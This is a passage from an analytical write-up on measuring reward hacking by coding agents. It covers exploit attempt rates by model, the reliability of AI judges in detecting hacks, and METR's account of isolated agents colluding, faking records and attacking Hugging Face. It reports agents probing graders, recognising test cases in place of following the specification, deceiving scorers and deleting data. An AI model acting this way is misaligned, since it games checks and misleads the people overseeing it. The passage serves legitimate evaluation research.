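| Incomplete work | 9 | 13 | 4 |
| Overfitting | 2.5 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Faulty gold label | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 30 | 14 |

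Exploits account for a sixth of the gap at N = 64 but about a third of the increase caused by selection. A team that looked only at the larger audit might focus on incomplete work and neglect exploits, which grow faster. Correcting the faulty labels also puts the gap at N = 64 closer to 25 points, before any other correction for label error.

The split is less precise than it looks in the table. With 10 exploits among the 60 runs read, the 95% interval for the exploits' contribution to the gap is about 3 to 8 points.

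If the verifier gives probabilities and not just a pass or a fail, each run contributes its own difference v − g, where v is its verifier score and g is its gold score. The gap is then

V − G = Σ (share of runs in category c) × (average of v − g in category c),

summed over all categories. Correct runs need a category of their own, because a correct patch with a score of 0.9 contributes −0.1. Leaving those runs out would make the four causes add up to more than the gap.

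### Attempts and successes in SWE-Marathon

SWE-Marathon (Desai et al., June 2026) includes the largest audit of very long runs. It tested 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times each on every task, for 1,300 runs in total. The average run used 27.2 million tokens, the median run 7.6 million and the longest 877 million. Most of these tokens were earlier history sent to the model again, but the agents wrote an average of about 150,000 tokens per run, the length of a long novel.

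A judging model went through each run's log, submitted files and grader output. It gave every run a suspicion score from 0 to 1, based on what the code and commands did and not on how the agent described them. Desai and colleagues defined three tiers:

- **Attempt**: a score of at least 0.3. The agent took some step towards an exploit, such as probing the grader.
- **Shipped exploit**: a score of at least 0.85. The submission contains a deliberate bypass.
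- **Successful exploit**: a shipped exploit that also earned the reward.

The attempt tier contained 179 runs (13.8%), and 132 of these shipped an exploit (10.2% of all runs). None of the 132 earned any reward. Moving the cutoffs slightly would change little, because most scores are near 0 or above 0.85.

| Model | Runs | Attempts | Shipped exploits | Share shipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
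| GPT-5.5 | 200 | 57 | 52 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 200 | 55 | 44 | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 16 | 12 | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 10 | 9 | 9.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 200 | 17 | 11 | 5.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100 | 4 | 2 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 200 | 10 | 1 | 0.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.0% |

The separate tiers matter because attempts reflect the agents' behavior, while successes also depend on how well the benchmark resists exploits. Reporting only successes would give every model a rate of zero. Models also differ in how often they submit an exploit after attempting it. GPT-5.5 submitted the exploit in 52 of its 57 attempts, but the two Claude models did so in only 2 of 19.

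The grader's record reflects a lot of preparation. Before release, the team told agents to cheat and patched 12 weaknesses that this exposed. Many tasks also check for tampering and set the reward to zero if they detect it. In the most elaborate attempt to cheat, an agent about 1,500 steps into a largely honest run wrote a routine that recognised the test cases instead of applying the specification. The attempt failed because the grader rebuilt its tests at scoring time.

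A result of 0 successes in 132 is compatible with a success rate of up to 2.2%. It also covers only exploits that the judge recognised, so one that got past both the grader and the judge would count as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore call their rates lower bounds. Each run was audited only once, and they expect that rereading the runs could move the rates by several percentage points, which is a lot for a rate of 13.8%.

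SWE-Marathon involves no search among candidates, so its results contain no gap, but they do suggest how one could arise. A run that loses its reward because it tampered can still pass a large share of the ordinary tests. A verifier that ranked runs by that share might choose an exploit over honest but unfinished work. GPT-5.5 shipped an exploit in 26% of its runs. Shipped exploits by any model occurred on only 10 of the 20 tasks, so the chance that a pool of eight GPT-5.5 runs contains at least one can't be much above half. It would be 91% if the exploits were spread evenly over the tasks.

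### How well readers detect exploits and mistakes

Both the audit and the failure analysis in SWE-Marathon use a model to read the runs. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a set of 517 coding runs for testing such models, 268 of which contain a reward hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs as realistic conversations averaging 26 turns. Three software engineers then reviewed them and rejected about a fifth.

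The best judge, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it read runs one at a time and 63% when it could compare runs side by side. The paper calls this measure the Detection Rate, but it is a macro F1 score, not the share of hacks caught. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged runs that contain a hack) with recall (the share of hacks that the judge flags), and macro F1 averages the F1 for hacked runs with the F1 for honest ones. With TRACE's mix of runs, tossing a coin would score about 50%. A score of 45% leaves room for a very high miss rate, because a judge that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would get the same score. Both comparisons are approximate, since Deshpande and colleagues varied the mix in their tests.

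An auditor can easily compare runs in a search experiment, since whole-run selection already produces several runs of each task. However, the judges in TRACE did best when most of the runs they compared contained no exploits. A group of top-scoring runs may contain more exploits, so the auditor should include some ordinary runs as well.

The judges were much better at catching mechanical exploits, such as changing a test, than ones that depend on the purpose of the task. Deshpande and colleagues read the judges' reasoning and found that many misses had a social cause. The judges often accepted work that the user in the conversation had accepted, and they were lenient when the agent openly admitted to a shortcut. An auditor can reduce this problem by showing readers the submission and the commands first, and the agent's explanations afterwards.

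The three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9% of runs, despite their low scores. So a second model's agreement about a run is weak evidence that the first model was right.

Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on naturally occurring mistakes. Their benchmark has 1,423 runs from software engineering, computer use and science. The figures below are for the 600 software runs, except the last two columns, which cover only the 306 that failed.

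| Judge | Precision | Recall | First mistake located exactly | Within three steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 82.0% | 21.9% | 48.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.3% | 70.6% | 26.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 19.1% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.7% | 66.2% | 17.9% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 62.1% | 12.1% | 30.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.0% | 31.7% | 7.2% | 17.3% |
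| Flagging every run | 51.0% | 100% | – | – |

The last row, calculated for comparison, has an F1 of 67.5%, and the best judge reached 69.9%. For computer use, Rahman and colleagues report an F1 of up to 88.2%, but three quarters of those runs failed, so flagging every run would give 85.7%. Current judges can help decide which runs a person should read first, but their verdicts are too unreliable to divide a gap into its components on their own.

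Reading only the end of a run would not help much, because the final step looked correct in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs. About 43% of failures had no single decisive mistake and went wrong gradually. Requiring the reader to name one fatal step will produce arbitrary answers for those runs.

Some agents did damage in runs that passed. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, and its run still counted as solved. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, and a simple text search missed 77% of them. None of this shows up in V − G if both checks cover only the finished work.

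Training can improve the reader. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the human labels, and it located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger judges. Scout was also a good verifier. When it chose among finished runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose from the same runs, a difference of about five tasks out of 89. But the same model can't serve as both verifier and auditor in one experiment, because selection would favour the runs whose faults it overlooks.

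### When the reader has to infer a motive

Calling an exploit deliberate is a claim about the agent's intent, which can be hard to judge from the evidence. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tried to reconstruct why. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Three investigators had six days to work with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

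METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and mark every motive that appeared in the reasoning. Ninety-seven of the 100 showed interest in how the evaluation scored them, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. When asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the AI readers picked the scoring system for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. METR considers the boundary between these motives ambiguous and did not have time to check the classification in detail, so the counts that allow several motives per agent are more informative than those that allow only one.

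The agents' actions are hard to explain from the outside because their beliefs were sometimes wrong. Many tried to make their records look legitimate because they expected the scorer to inspect them, but OpenAI had never implemented such an inspection. A reader who considered only which actions could raise the score would have seen no reason for this effort.

The case also shows that a faulty gold label can lead to exploits. The benchmark's own estimate is that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be attacked in the way the task requires. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those given impossible tasks. Auditors who only label such runs "exploit" would miss the easiest remedy, which is to remove the impossible tasks.

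METR reports that its AI readers made errors that the investigators noticed only after some time. The readers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and one summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The reader model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents involved. An auditor should preferably use a model that took no part in the runs.

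Agents had faked some of the tool outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly as small tests, and system resets had erased parts of others. To find out how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimate that the transcripts contain just over 90% of the board's activity. An experimenter can run the same check in any audit that has a second record of what the agents did, such as network logs.

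### Estimating how many exploits the audit missed

The number of exploits an audit finds is hard to interpret without an estimate of how many it missed. Auditors usually check for missed exploits by reading a random sample of unflagged runs. Thaman's reviewers read 50 and found no exploits.

Let m be the share of unflagged runs that contain an exploit. The chance of finding none in 50 random runs is (1 − m)^50. The largest m that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies

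(1 − m)^50 = 0.05, which gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%.

This is the 95% confidence bound of about 6% mentioned earlier. For larger samples, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so it falls to 3% after about 100 clean readings and to 1% after about 300.

Because most runs are unflagged, even a low miss rate can matter. Desai and colleagues did not measure their miss rate. If someone read 50 of the 1,121 SWE-Marathon runs below the attempt tier and found no attempts, the 1,121 could still include 65 undetected attempts, which would raise the attempt rate from 13.8% to 18.8%.

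The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every exploit in the sample. If the reader catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 5.8% to 7.3%, and at 50% it is 11.6%. Mixing in runs with known exploits would measure the share the reader catches, as planted faults do for expert graders.

Readers who rely on the agent's stated reasoning will miss some exploits. Rogero quotes Thaman's figure that 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification in the agent's reasoning, which leaves more than a quarter without one. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) describes a way to detect such cases in mathematics and programming tasks by measuring how much reasoning effort the model needed. Effort may be a clue in long tasks too. In SWE-Marathon, runs with an attempted exploit used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. An auditor could add successful runs that used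 unusually few tokens to the random sample, as long as the bound on m comes only from the random part.

In the example with the 30-point gap, the most important unflagged runs are the 220 submissions that both checks accepted. If someone reads 50 of them at random and finds no exploit, as many as 13 of the 220 could still be exploits that both checks missed. G would then be about 3 points too high, so the true gap would be about 3 points wider than measured.
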